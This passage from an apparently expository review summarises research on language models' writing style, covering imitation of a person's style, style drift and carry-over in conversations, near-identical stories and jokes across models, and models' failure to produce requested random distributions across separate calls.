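A reanalysis of the same data is much more favourable to the models. In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) reproduced the main findings of Baumler and colleagues, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write the 324 texts from scratch. Each model got the participant's details and one of the two texts the participant had written alone. The researchers withheld the other text and used it to score every version with LUAR.

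| Version | Average similarity to the hidden text |
|---|---|
| o4-mini's draft | 0.498 |
| Draft after human editing | 0.546 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, given a sample | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5, given a sample | 0.649 |
| The participant's other unaided text | 0.701 |

The last row shows how similar two texts by the same person usually are, so it serves as a ceiling. The original draft scores 0.203 below that ceiling. Human editing closed 0.048 of the gap, or 24%, while the two newer models closed 71 to 75%. The newer models also beat the human edit on 77% and 79% of the tasks.

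The models' texts shared little wording with the sample, so they did not succeed by copying it. In an earlier version of the experiment, Maier and colleagues gave the models both of the participant's texts, including the one used for scoring. After they corrected this, the models' lead shrank but remained large.

This is good evidence that a current model with a sample of someone's writing can get closer to that person's measured style than the person gets by editing a generic draft. It doesn't show that models are better than people at writing in a personal style because, as Maier and colleagues point out, they compared two ways of working. The editors started from a draft by a model that had never seen their writing and had to remove its habits one at a time, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could avoid many of those habits from the start.

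The sample can't be the whole explanation, because the models Wang and colleagues tested had five samples and still did badly on blogs and Reddit posts. Those models were at least a year older, and the writing tasks were also different. A 150-word thank-you letter leaves less room for personal quirks than a blog post does.

The measures differ too. Wang and colleagues used a classifier that picked one author out of 50 to 150, so an imitation could score well only if the classifier could tell whose style it was. Maier and colleagues compared each imitation only with its own author's hidden text. A model could improve on that measure by picking up traits most participants shared, such as plainer wording than o4-mini's, without capturing what distinguished any one of them. Checking whether each imitation was closer to its own author than to the other 80 would rule this out. Baumler and colleagues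 ran that check on the human edits, and the edits passed.

Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. Giving o4-mini the same writing sample would show how much of the improvement comes from the sample and how much from the newer models. Showing participants the imitations would also help, because they were already satisfied with their own edits, and a higher LUAR score doesn't measure whether they would rather put their name on the model's version.

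## Can a model keep a style steady on request?

Some users want a consistent style. A company may want its support chatbot to sound the same in every reply, and a programmer who feeds a model's answers into other software needs them all in one format. Keeping a style steady seems easier than varying it, since models readily repeat themselves.

But low spread only means that the same text keeps producing similar answers. Rewording the question or lengthening the conversation changes the probabilities, which can then be just as concentrated on a different answer. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, reports that when asked for a random digit in a new chat, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of cases. After a long conversation, it answered 7 in 77% of cases. Both sets of answers have little spread, but the total variation distance between them is at least 0.71, because the share of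 3s fell from 94% to at most 23%.

A temperature of zero doesn't solve this, because two different texts can still give very different answers.

### When the wording changes

*Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tested five compact models at temperature zero on 150 queries of four types, each reworded five ways without changing the content. The models often replied in conversational prose to reworded queries that called for a bare label or a single choice. Only about 22% of the replies contained the correct label anywhere, and about 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. Task type predicted these failures better than the choice of model did.

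The 22% is a generous count, since a whole paragraph would qualify if it contained the right label. But the strength of this evidence for fragility depends on the rewordings. If one changed "Answer with one word, positive or negative" to "What is the mood of this review?", a conversational reply would be reasonable.

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), avoided this problem by keeping the format requirement in every version. They had eight small open models sort 4,000 short news items into four categories and return each result as JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The original prompt and its three rewordings all specified the same fields and limits. The table shows how often four of the models returned valid JSON:

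| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 31% | 98% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 15% | 28% | 96% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38% | 29% | 89% | 14% |

No single wording worked for all the models. Rewording 3 worked well for Llama but failed badly with Qwen, while rewording 2 did the reverse. Each figure is an average of three runs over all 4,000 items, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Qwen and Llama still mostly chose the same categories, often for more than 90% of the items, so the rewording changed the form of the answers far more than their content.

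A model can also be consistent without following instructions. The models were told to return only the JSON, but none did so in more than about 15% of its replies under any wording of the prompt. Falcon3 7B consistently broke this rule, almost never returning the JSON alone. Larger models may keep to a format better than these.

### Taking over another model's conversation

The earlier turns of a conversation also affect style, even when a different model wrote them. In Tian's main experiment, one model answered the first four turns of a chat and a second model answered from the fifth turn on. The second model received the first model's answers in place of its own earlier answers.

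Tian used a classifier trained to tell eleven models apart to estimate the odds that the first model in a conversation had written a given reply. When a second model took over the conversation, the natural logarithm of these odds for its reply rose by 6.52 on average across ten pairs of models, which multiplies the odds by about 680. The odds can start so low that the second model often remains recognisable even after a rise of this size. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the classifier correctly ruled out Sonnet as the author 72% of the time, down from 97% for replies in DeepSeek's own conversations. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, this rate fell from 87% to 54%.

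The second model might have used the same terms only because it was continuing the same subject. To separate style from content, Tian had models rewrite the first four answers while keeping their meaning, and left the user's fifth message unchanged. When an outside model did the rewriting, the shift shrank by 2.73 or 4.33, depending on the rewriter. When the second model rewrote the answers itself, the shift shrank by 3.61 for the open models that Tian ran locally, but that may be only because a model's own text is easier for it to continue.

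Another version of the test avoids that objection. Tian had a third model rewrite the answers and checked whether the second model's reply now resembled the third model's writing. It did, and the score for the third model rose by 1.96, about a sevenfold increase in odds. Some rewrites had lost content, and filtering these out more strictly reduced the rise to 1.14, or about threefold. The second model had written none of this history, so the most likely explanation is that it imitated the third model's style.

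Part of that style is formatting. Removing the markdown from the history eliminated 63% of the shift when a cheaper model from the same company took over, but only 23% when a local model took over.

Tian also gave two other models three sample passages and asked them to rewrite the history to match the passages' style. The rewrites lost the old style but didn't acquire the new one, so Tian dropped that experiment. Models may therefore pick up a style from a conversation more easily than they reproduce it on request. This comparison is loose, though, because different models did the two tasks.

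Six turns after the takeover, the shift was still 6.24, close to the original 6.52. This is hard to reconcile with Tian's description of the shift as decaying within one or two turns and then staying above zero. The evidence that the shift persists is therefore clearer than the evidence of how large it remains. In the local models, most of the lasting part disappeared when Tian replaced the first model's answers with the second model's own restatements, so the old answers were still influencing the second model. On an unrelated new task, the shift averaged 1.48, but it was weak for most of the local models.

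Some models shift much less than others. When they took over from a local model, GPT-6.1 Sol shifted by 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 3.98, compared with 6.8 to 12.9 for local models. Tian's conversations also used scripted user messages. With messages from real users, the shift was about the same or somewhat smaller for two pairs of local models, but fell to about half for one other pair and under a third for another. Still, someone who switches to a cheaper model partway through a chat may get a style closer to the old model's than they would in a new chat.

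### Drift over a long conversation

Models often drift out of a requested style in long conversations, even when they begin in it. This is unexpected if earlier answers influence later ones, because the model's own replies in that style should act as examples.

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) measured this with 100 scripted conversations of 100 user messages each. (This is a different Tian.) They ran every script on three models under three conditions: no style instruction, an instruction to be sarcastic and mocking, and an instruction to be cold and machine-like. An AI judge scored all 90,000 replies on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average distance between the scores of a styled reply and those of the same model's default reply to the same message.

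| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

When told to be sarcastic, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini moved about 60% of the way back to the default style, while Gemini moved only 4%. The cold style faded by 15 to 28% in all three models. Both styles faded more than twice as much in conversations about money, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

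The sarcasm scores measure harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication, so a model that stayed ironic but stopped insulting the user would count as drifting. The cold style is better evidence about ordinary requests, since a user may well want plain answers without sympathy. Reani and colleagues also used a sliding window, which keeps only part of a long conversation in the model's input, so some of the drift could come from text that was dropped.

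Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found drift even though their conversations fit well within the models' limits. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds at temperature zero. Scores for speaking style, knowledge of the character and staying in role all fell as the conversations went on. The decline was steeper when users asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they interviewed the character. Larger models also declined, but less than smaller ones.

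The researchers also cut each conversation at several points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so that only the preceding conversation differed. They looked for word patterns that distinguished in-character answers from the model's default answers. Answers at the end of the conversations had 41% fewer of these patterns than answers at the start. The models were returning to their usual way of writing rather than becoming erratic. Few users will see the full effect, because these conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats.

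In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) told five models that produce speech to use a particular speaking style. None kept it up over several turns, although they could still recall the instruction when asked. Having a model restate the instruction reduced the problem. The models did worse when the instruction was in the system message than when it was in a user message, even though developers use system messages for rules that should cover a whole conversation.

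A model's default manner can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activations of three open models along a direction linked to their usual assistant character. The activations often moved away from that character in conversations about philosophy or therapy, but generally not in coding conversations. The tone may therefore change with the subject even if the user never asks for a special style.

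It is unclear why a model's own sarcastic replies don't keep it sarcastic. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description of the character. Small lapses might also build up, since each slightly milder reply becomes an example for the next. Testing this second explanation would require replacing the milder replies with fully sarcastic ones and checking whether the drift stops.

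### Instructions against examples

Tian did not tell the second model how to write, so no style instruction conflicted with the earlier answers. In the drift experiments, the model's early replies matched the style instructions, and Reani and colleagues also included three sample dialogues in theirs. These experiments show that instructions and earlier replies both affect a model's style, but not which has the stronger effect.

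Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested whether models follow an instruction when earlier turns in the conversation contradict it. The user asked for one behaviour, such as a fixed word, a particular language or a persona, but up to 50 prewritten assistant turns showed another. Across 16 instructions, the 13 models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%.

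A single contrary example can be enough to override an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B was told to use one word in place of another, such as "letter" for a mouse. The instruction made the new word the more likely completion, but one later sentence that used "mouse" normally made the old word more likely again. The experiment tested word meanings in one model, so it only suggests what might happen with tone.

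In both of these experiments, the instruction came first and the contrary text followed. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) reversed the order, placing a new, contradictory instruction after about 20,000 tokens of history. On its style-change test, the reported success rates were 95% and 100%. This suggests that repeating a style instruction late in a long chat helps, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding about restating it. But the experiments used different models and tasks, so a cleaner test would move one instruction from the beginning to the end of the same conversation.

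If a chat has slipped into the wrong tone, users can also remove the unwanted examples by opening a new chat. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that models exploring a maze imitated earlier moves in their context whether those moves were good or bad. Clipping the history, which also removes earlier examples, made the models less dependent on a bad start.

No study has yet directly compared how an instruction and a model's earlier replies affect ordinary prose style. "Always output 5" needs no interpretation, but a model told to "stay formal" has to work out what that means for each new answer. A researcher could give a model ten casual replies as its own earlier turns, tell it to write formally, and compare the result with what it writes when given only the replies or only the instruction. Camassa and Shiller's persona tests come closest, but a persona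 is much easier to recognise than a slight change in formality or sentence length.

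## Do stories differ when the model is asked to make them different?

The forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* describes a test of three leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given the prompt "Tell me a funny joke" in a new chat, all three told the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because atoms make up everything. The author then asked each model for five more jokes, and only one joke appeared in more than one list.

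Repeated requests to one model also give narrow results. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT. After they removed duplicates, opening remarks and formatting differences, 128 were left, and some of those were rewordings of the same pun. The atoms joke was among the 25 most frequent. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten jokes from one fine-tuned model. Three are the atoms joke and four are about a chicken at a séance.

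Small changes in the request can break the pattern. For Axios' *AI asks* (2025), reporters asked five chatbots for the funniest joke they knew. Only Claude and Meta AI gave the same joke, and none of the five gave the atoms joke.

Models also repeat themselves when they write stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four small current models from different developers to write or tell a story, 5,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% mentioned a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in published novels. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, a software engineer who prompted Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini with "tell me a story" also kept getting stories about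 lighthouses, clockmakers and explorers.

The prompt "Write a story" contains no premise, so a fairer test is to give the model a premise and then ask for something different. Asking reduces the repetition, but the new stories still resemble other models' stories more than they resemble human ones.

### Comparing stories three at a time

The best evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026). Thennal and Hatzel took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others reply with short stories. For each prompt, they chose two human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote two stories per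 prompt.

The researchers defined similarity by theme, course of events and outcome, and instructed human annotators to ignore style, setting, names and length. For example, a story about a crew cut off from the world on a voyage to America shares a theme with one about a crew cut off on a flight to Mars. Two stories can therefore count as similar even if they have no sentences in common.

Similarity is hard to rate on a scale, so annotators read three stories and chose which of two was closer to the third. To measure Claude's self-similarity, for example, they compared one of its stories with its other story for the same prompt and with a story from another source. Self-similarity is the share of these comparisons in which annotators chose Claude's other story as the closer one. The score would be about 50% if Claude's two stories were no closer to each other than to stories from other sources.

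Most of the large and mid-sized models scored between 80% and 90%, and human writers scored 30.8%. The lowest model score was 62.6%, for an early version of OLMo 3 7B, a small open model.

The human figure comes from comparing two different people, so "self-similarity" is a misleading name for it. A score below 50% means that a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. We would expect this if human stories differ in many directions and model stories stay near the middle. Suppose the human stories were points spread evenly around a circle, with every model story at the centre. Each human story would be closer to the centre than to another randomly chosen human story two times in three, so people would score 33%.

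These percentages don't measure how alike two stories are, since a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. They also depend on which other sources are in the pool. Thennal and Hatzel ran separate comparisons for three groups of models, with GPT-5 as the judge, and kept only its most confident verdicts. The same human stories scored 6.8% against four frontier models, 21.6% against mid-sized open models and 50.0% against three versions of OLMo 3 7B. According to the researchers, the OLMo stories were unlike any human story, so a human story was about as far from them as from another person's story, and each side won half the time.

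The study doesn't compare two stories from one model with two stories by one person, who might also repeat themselves. Its comparisons between models largely make up for this, because different models are more like different authors. When annotators had to choose whether one model's story was closer to a human story or to a second model's story, they chose the second model's 91% of the time.

That figure is based on only 28 sets of three stories. Two human annotators judged each of 100 sets in all, and they agreed on 86% of them. For the tens of thousands of other comparisons, Thennal and Hatzel used three automatic methods, which agreed with the annotators on 77 to 82% of judgments. The main scores come from a method that first reduces each story to a summary of its theme, events and outcome, so shared phrasing is unlikely to explain them. The scores may not hold for novels or professional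 writers, since all the human stories were short, popular pieces by amateurs.

### How much of the similarity comes from the prompt?

Two answers to the same prompt will be somewhat alike no matter who writes them. This is the main point in a dispute over an earlier study led by Liwei Jiang, which described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind". The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* reports that Jiang's team had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. The answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

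Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many other comparisons, such as a glacier or a candle, were rarer still.

Their more important objection is to the baseline. Jiang's team treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, so some convergence remains,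 but much less than the first baseline suggests.

Jiang's team also had no human answers to compare with. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, and they might do so as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Thennal and Hatzel do have human stories for the same prompts, so their result is harder to dismiss.

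*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026), the largest recent comparison between models, also lacks a human baseline. It analysed 51,240 stories that five models wrote from 10,248 prompts, using 213 features such as point of view, relationships and the order of events. Two models' stories were 41% closer when they came from the same prompt than when they came from different prompts on similar subjects. The figure fell to 25% when the comparison included only very similar prompts. A shared prompt clearly makes models' stories more alike, but it might have just as much effect on stories by human writers.

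Those stories come from *StoryScope* (2026), which also compared them with human writing. It found that the human stories varied more in structure, while the AI stories were tidier in cause and effect, more chronological and more explicit about their themes. But the models also had storytelling habits of their own. A classifier that used only narrative features to choose among six sources scored 68.4% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications.

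### Asking for a different story

Thennal and Hatzel also had groups of models take turns writing stories for the same prompt. They gave each model all the earlier stories, including those by other models in its group, and asked it to make the next one "as different from previous stories as possible".

Self-similarity fell, but for most models it stayed higher than their similarity to other models. Stories by different models also remained much closer to each other than to the human stories. GPT-5.2's stories were especially likely to win a comparison, whichever model had written the reference. This suggests that they were near the middle of the pool and stayed fairly generic even with the other stories in view.

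This is weaker evidence than the main result. The judge was a small model that the researchers had trained on GPT-5's verdicts, and they checked it against human annotators only on stories written without the instruction. The test is also relative, so even if the instruction had doubled the distance between the models' stories, those stories could still be closer to each other than to human ones. We can conclude that the instruction didn't give the models a human range of plots, but not that it had little effect.

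The earlier stories may even have worked against the instruction. Models tend to imitate text already in the conversation, as the experiments on switching models mid-conversation showed. A long list of similar stories shows a model what to avoid but also gives it examples to imitate. To separate these effects, researchers could give the same instruction with and without the earlier stories.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried something close to the second version. They asked models to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach, without showing them any earlier answers. Among the answers that an AI labeller could classify by central idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, meaning how many equally common ideas would produce the same spread, rose from 3.34 to 3.97, which could easily be chance.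 The labeller also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, so the true change is uncertain. Measures based on embeddings rose much more, but they can rise with new wording as well as new ideas.

Seeing earlier answers does help on some tasks. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), models that had settled on a few solutions to a path-finding problem recovered some variety when they produced their answers one after another. Paths are easy to compare with earlier ones, but a model can change every name and sentence in a story and still repeat the plot. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues used a more elaborate method to vary character names, the average similarity between whole stories fell by only 0.013 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Methods that vary the outline before the writing starts look more promising. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026), one such method raised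 GPT-5-mini's diversity score from 4.96 to 8.71.

Changing the sampling settings helped only one of the three versions of OLMo 3 7B that Thennal and Hatzel tested. The versions were saved after instruction tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The table shows the effect of raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Effect on self-similarity |
|---|---|
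| After instruction tuning | Fell from 99.2% to 76.9% |
| After preference training | Little change |
| After reinforcement learning | Little change |

Even at 1.0, the first version's stories were rarely closer to a human story than to another model's. Varying top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens from the draw, had no consistent effect on any version. Having models reason before writing made no consistent difference either. Self-similarity rose from 83.5% to 89.8% for Qwen3 and fell slightly for a larger OLMo model.

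A high enough temperature clearly changes the wording and eventually makes the text incoherent, so the online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* goes too far when it calls temperature useless after preference training. However, Thennal and Hatzel measured plots, which can stay the same even when the wording changes.

### What models write about when nobody gives them a topic

Asking for a story limits the output to fiction. Kwon and Zou (2026) removed that limit in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* by giving 16 open models openings with no subject, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and letting them continue. They also left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's.

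The 256,000 resulting texts covered subjects from cooking and archaeology to law, but each family of models had its own most common subjects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models produced literature most often, at 9.1%, followed by psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek models wrote about religion in 4.6% of cases, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Size made little difference within a family. The two GPT-OSS models had nearly the same mix of subjects, although one is six times as large as the other.

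These differences contrast with the lighthouses that appear in stories from every developer's models. The two studies used mostly different models, but the form of the request probably matters too. When Kwon and Zou restored the chat template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted instead of choosing a subject. They also found that templates often reduced the variety of the output. Someone using an ordinary chatbot will therefore see little of this range, even though the same networks can produce it without any instruction to be different.

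## Why can a model describe a spread of answers but not produce it?

Nobody can say exactly how varied a set of stories should be, but some requests specify an exact split. If a user wants A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, 200 separate calls should return about 140 As and 60 Bs. GPT-4o can easily state that split, but it returned A all 200 times in the experiment by Jang and colleagues mentioned earlier.

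### One answer, 200 times

The instruction did affect the answers. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages to ask for B 70% of the time, all 200 answers were B. Told to always output 5, GPT-4o did so in every call. Told to output 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4, it output 1 in every call. It followed the ban on 2, 3 and 4, which a single answer can violate, but not the even split, which shows up only over many answers.

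The model may take "A 70%, B 30%" as a question about which answer is likelier. Each call contains the request only once, and a single reply of "A" doesn't violate it. Many people asked once would probably say A too. This could explain failures when one answer should be more likely, but not when all the answers should be equally likely. When asked to give each digit from 1 to 5 equally often, GPT-4o answered 3 in 94% of calls.

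Simple requests for something random gave similar results. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls when asked for one from 1 to 10. It picked G in 47% of calls for a random letter and heads in 85% of coin flips. When asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, it always answered between 0.27 and 0.76, a range that would contain only about half of truly random decimals.

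Banning the favourite answer produced a new favourite, as it did with character names. After Jang and colleagues banned 42, GPT-4o never used it but picked 37 in 52% of calls. With 7 banned, it picked 3 in 71% of calls. With G banned, the most common letter was K, at only 16%. Each ban increased the spread somewhat, but the answers were still far from random.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't fix it

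For a 70/30 split, the logit for A should exceed the logit for B by the natural logarithm of 70/30, which is 0.85 nats. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats.

Even with a gap of 14 nats, B would appear about once in 1.2 million draws at temperature 1. Someone would have to repeat the 200-call experiment about 6,000 times to expect one B.

OpenAI's interface allows temperatures up to 2. A temperature of 2 halves the gap from 14 nats to 7, so B would appear about once in 1,100 draws. Shrinking the gap to 0.85 nats would take a temperature of nearly 17, but a small model can become incoherent at 1.5, as the earlier test on Llama showed.

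Asking for a spread of answers made GPT-4o favor one answer more strongly. When the prompt gave no percentages, the model favored A over B by 6.50 nats. Asking for 30% B widened the gap by 8.25 nats, which cut the odds of B by a factor of about 3,800. For a target with five options, the instruction moved the top two from a tie to a gap of more than 16 nats.

The gap between the top two answers was smaller, at 3.75 nats, when the target was 50% for one answer, 30% for a second and 20% for a third. A gap of that size still gives the leading answer about 98% of the draws, which is what Jang and colleagues observed.

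*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models at temperatures as high as 10. Higher temperatures brought the results somewhat closer to the target, but none passed a standard statistical test. At the most extreme temperatures, the models also often failed to answer in the required format.

### Why a list is easier

Suppose a user wants seven As and three Bs. In a single reply, the model can write AAAAAAABBB. This takes no randomness, because the model can work out from the text so far how many of each letter it still needs.

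In ten separate chats, the model can't keep count of its answers because it can't see the earlier ones. The answers can approach a 70/30 split only if the network gives A a probability of about 70% in every chat and the answer is drawn at random from those probabilities. A is a good answer in any one chat, but a model that always chooses it will produce ten As instead of about seven.

Jang and colleagues tested this by asking for lists of different lengths. The table shows the total variation distance from the target for two of their tasks.

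| Length of list | Digits 1 to 5, equally often | 70% A, 30% B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Asking for a list of one item fails just as an ordinary request does, but a list of five digits can contain each digit once, which reduces the distance to zero.

The lists have the right totals, but their order is not random. When Jang and colleagues requested ten separate lists of 20 items, the order was almost the same in all ten. Lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. A user who requested a new list each time and kept only the first item would therefore still not get the intended spread of answers. Gu and colleagues also found that, across many lists, the first number did not follow the target. One series of digits from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated every ten numbers.

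Gu and colleagues also requested one digit at a time but included all the earlier digits in each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the digits 0 to 9 fairly evenly, though it tended to avoid recent ones. When the prompt included only the previous digit, its choices were strongly biased again. This fits the idea that the model gets the proportions right by keeping count.

Models do worse on long lists. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 numbers in one reply. They did this for 15 probability distributions, such as the bell curve, and ran a statistical test on each set. The median model passed for one distribution, and the best passed for six. When the researchers requested each number in a separate call, ten of the models passed for none and the other passed for one.

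With 1,000 numbers, though, such a test detects even small errors, so the size of the errors is more informative. One of the 15 distributions was a 70/30 choice between 1 and 0. In lists, no model missed this target by more than 0.16. In separate calls, eight of the 11 models missed it by 0.27 to 0.32, about as much as a model that always gives the more likely answer.

### Ten ways of asking

A user who keeps getting 42 might try telling the model so. Jang and colleagues compared ten kinds of prompt on five target distributions, including a fair coin and the 70/30 split. They used eight to request one answer per call from GPT-4o and two to request the whole distribution in a single reply.

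| What the prompt did | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Asked for one answer | 0.52 |
| Reported the model's measured bias | 0.47 |
| Apologised for unclear instructions and restated the target | 0.48 |
| Described the bias in the third person, as that of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Named mode collapse and told the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Gave 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
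| Told the model to imagine a random draw step by step | 0.43 |
| Gave the model a procedure for random sampling | 0.48 |
| Asked for a list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| Asked for the percentages | 0.03 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer, and always the same one when several tied, would score 0.54 on these targets. The plain request and most of the corrections did barely better.

The prompt that reported the measured bias described what the model had done across 200 runs, which made clear that the request was about repeated calls. This prompt reduced the distance for the coin from 0.48 to 0.31 but did not change the distance for the 70/30 split.

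Naming the problem brought the 70/30 split down to a distance of 0.13, one of only two successes among the 40 combinations of prompt and target in which the model gave one answer per call. But it sometimes made the model overcorrect. Another target called for the digits 1 and 5 to come up 40% of the time each, and the digits 2, 3 and 4 a combined 20%. On that target the distance rose from 0.60 to 0.78, which means at least 78% of the answers were 2, 3 or 4.

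The sampling procedure shows most clearly where the process goes wrong. The prompt told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose the answer. For the 70/30 split, a number up to 0.70 meant A and a higher one meant B. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A. On two of the five-option targets, its answer usually didn't match its number.

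Models do much better when they are given the random number. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and seven colours to choose from. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that the number fell in the fifth, and answered purple, the fifth colour. For simple choices like this, even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 passed the statistical test. The models could therefore carry out the procedure but not supply the unpredictable number needed to start it.

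They don't do much better with random text. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, asked models for random strings drawn from 95 characters. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the characters in 1,000 strings. In a related test, Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". (Comparing two such strings cancels out much of the bias, and Guo and colleagues built a sampling method on this.)

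A language model's only source of randomness is the draw of each token, but models sometimes write as if they had a random number generator inside them. Gu and colleagues reproduce a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning about a random digit. The summary describes an internal random number generator producing a 3 and gives 3 as the answer, but Gemini then answered 8.

### Does the model know the right spread?

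Jang and colleagues call this a split between what a model "knows" and what it "does". The low distances at the bottom of the table are weak evidence of knowledge, because the prompt had already stated the target and GPT-4o only had to repeat it. A separate program then made the 200 random draws, and even a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.03 over that many draws.

An experiment with opinion surveys is a better test because the prompts did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point scales from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and had GPT-4o estimate the results in two ways. In the first, it answered each question as 100 simulated respondents, with one call per respondent and a prompt that gave the respondent's race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the second, they asked it in a single call what percentage of the population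 would choose each answer.

The simulated respondents' answers differed from the real results by 0.46 on average, and the direct description differed by 0.22. Matching the simulated respondents to the people who had answered each question did not reduce the distance, which was then 0.48.

To see why the simulation does so badly, suppose that 60% of people in every demographic group agree with a statement and 40% disagree. If the model gives the more likely answer for each simulated respondent, all 100 will agree. Each answer is a sensible guess about one person, but the overall share who agree is too high by 0.40.

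GPT-4o tended to give fixed answers. Jang and colleagues repeated 100 combinations of respondent and question 50 times each, and in 57 of them the answer was the same every time. A real person would also mostly repeat the same opinion, but a description of six traits fits many people, who don't all agree with each other.

However, one method uses questions about individuals and the other uses questions about a population, so the form of the answer may not be the only cause of the difference. An earlier study, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), kept the groups and questions the same and varied only how models expressed the distribution. The table shows GPT-4's results.

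| How GPT-4 expressed the distribution | Average distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.229 |
| A list of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Its probabilities for the next token | 0.550 |

The last row shows what separate calls would produce. Giving every option the same probability would have resulted in a distance of 0.363, so GPT-4's own probabilities were worse than equal ones. They still contained some useful information, because the distance fell to 0.273 after the researchers rescaled them with a temperature. The same rescaling barely helped Llama 3 70B, which went from 0.495 to 0.469.

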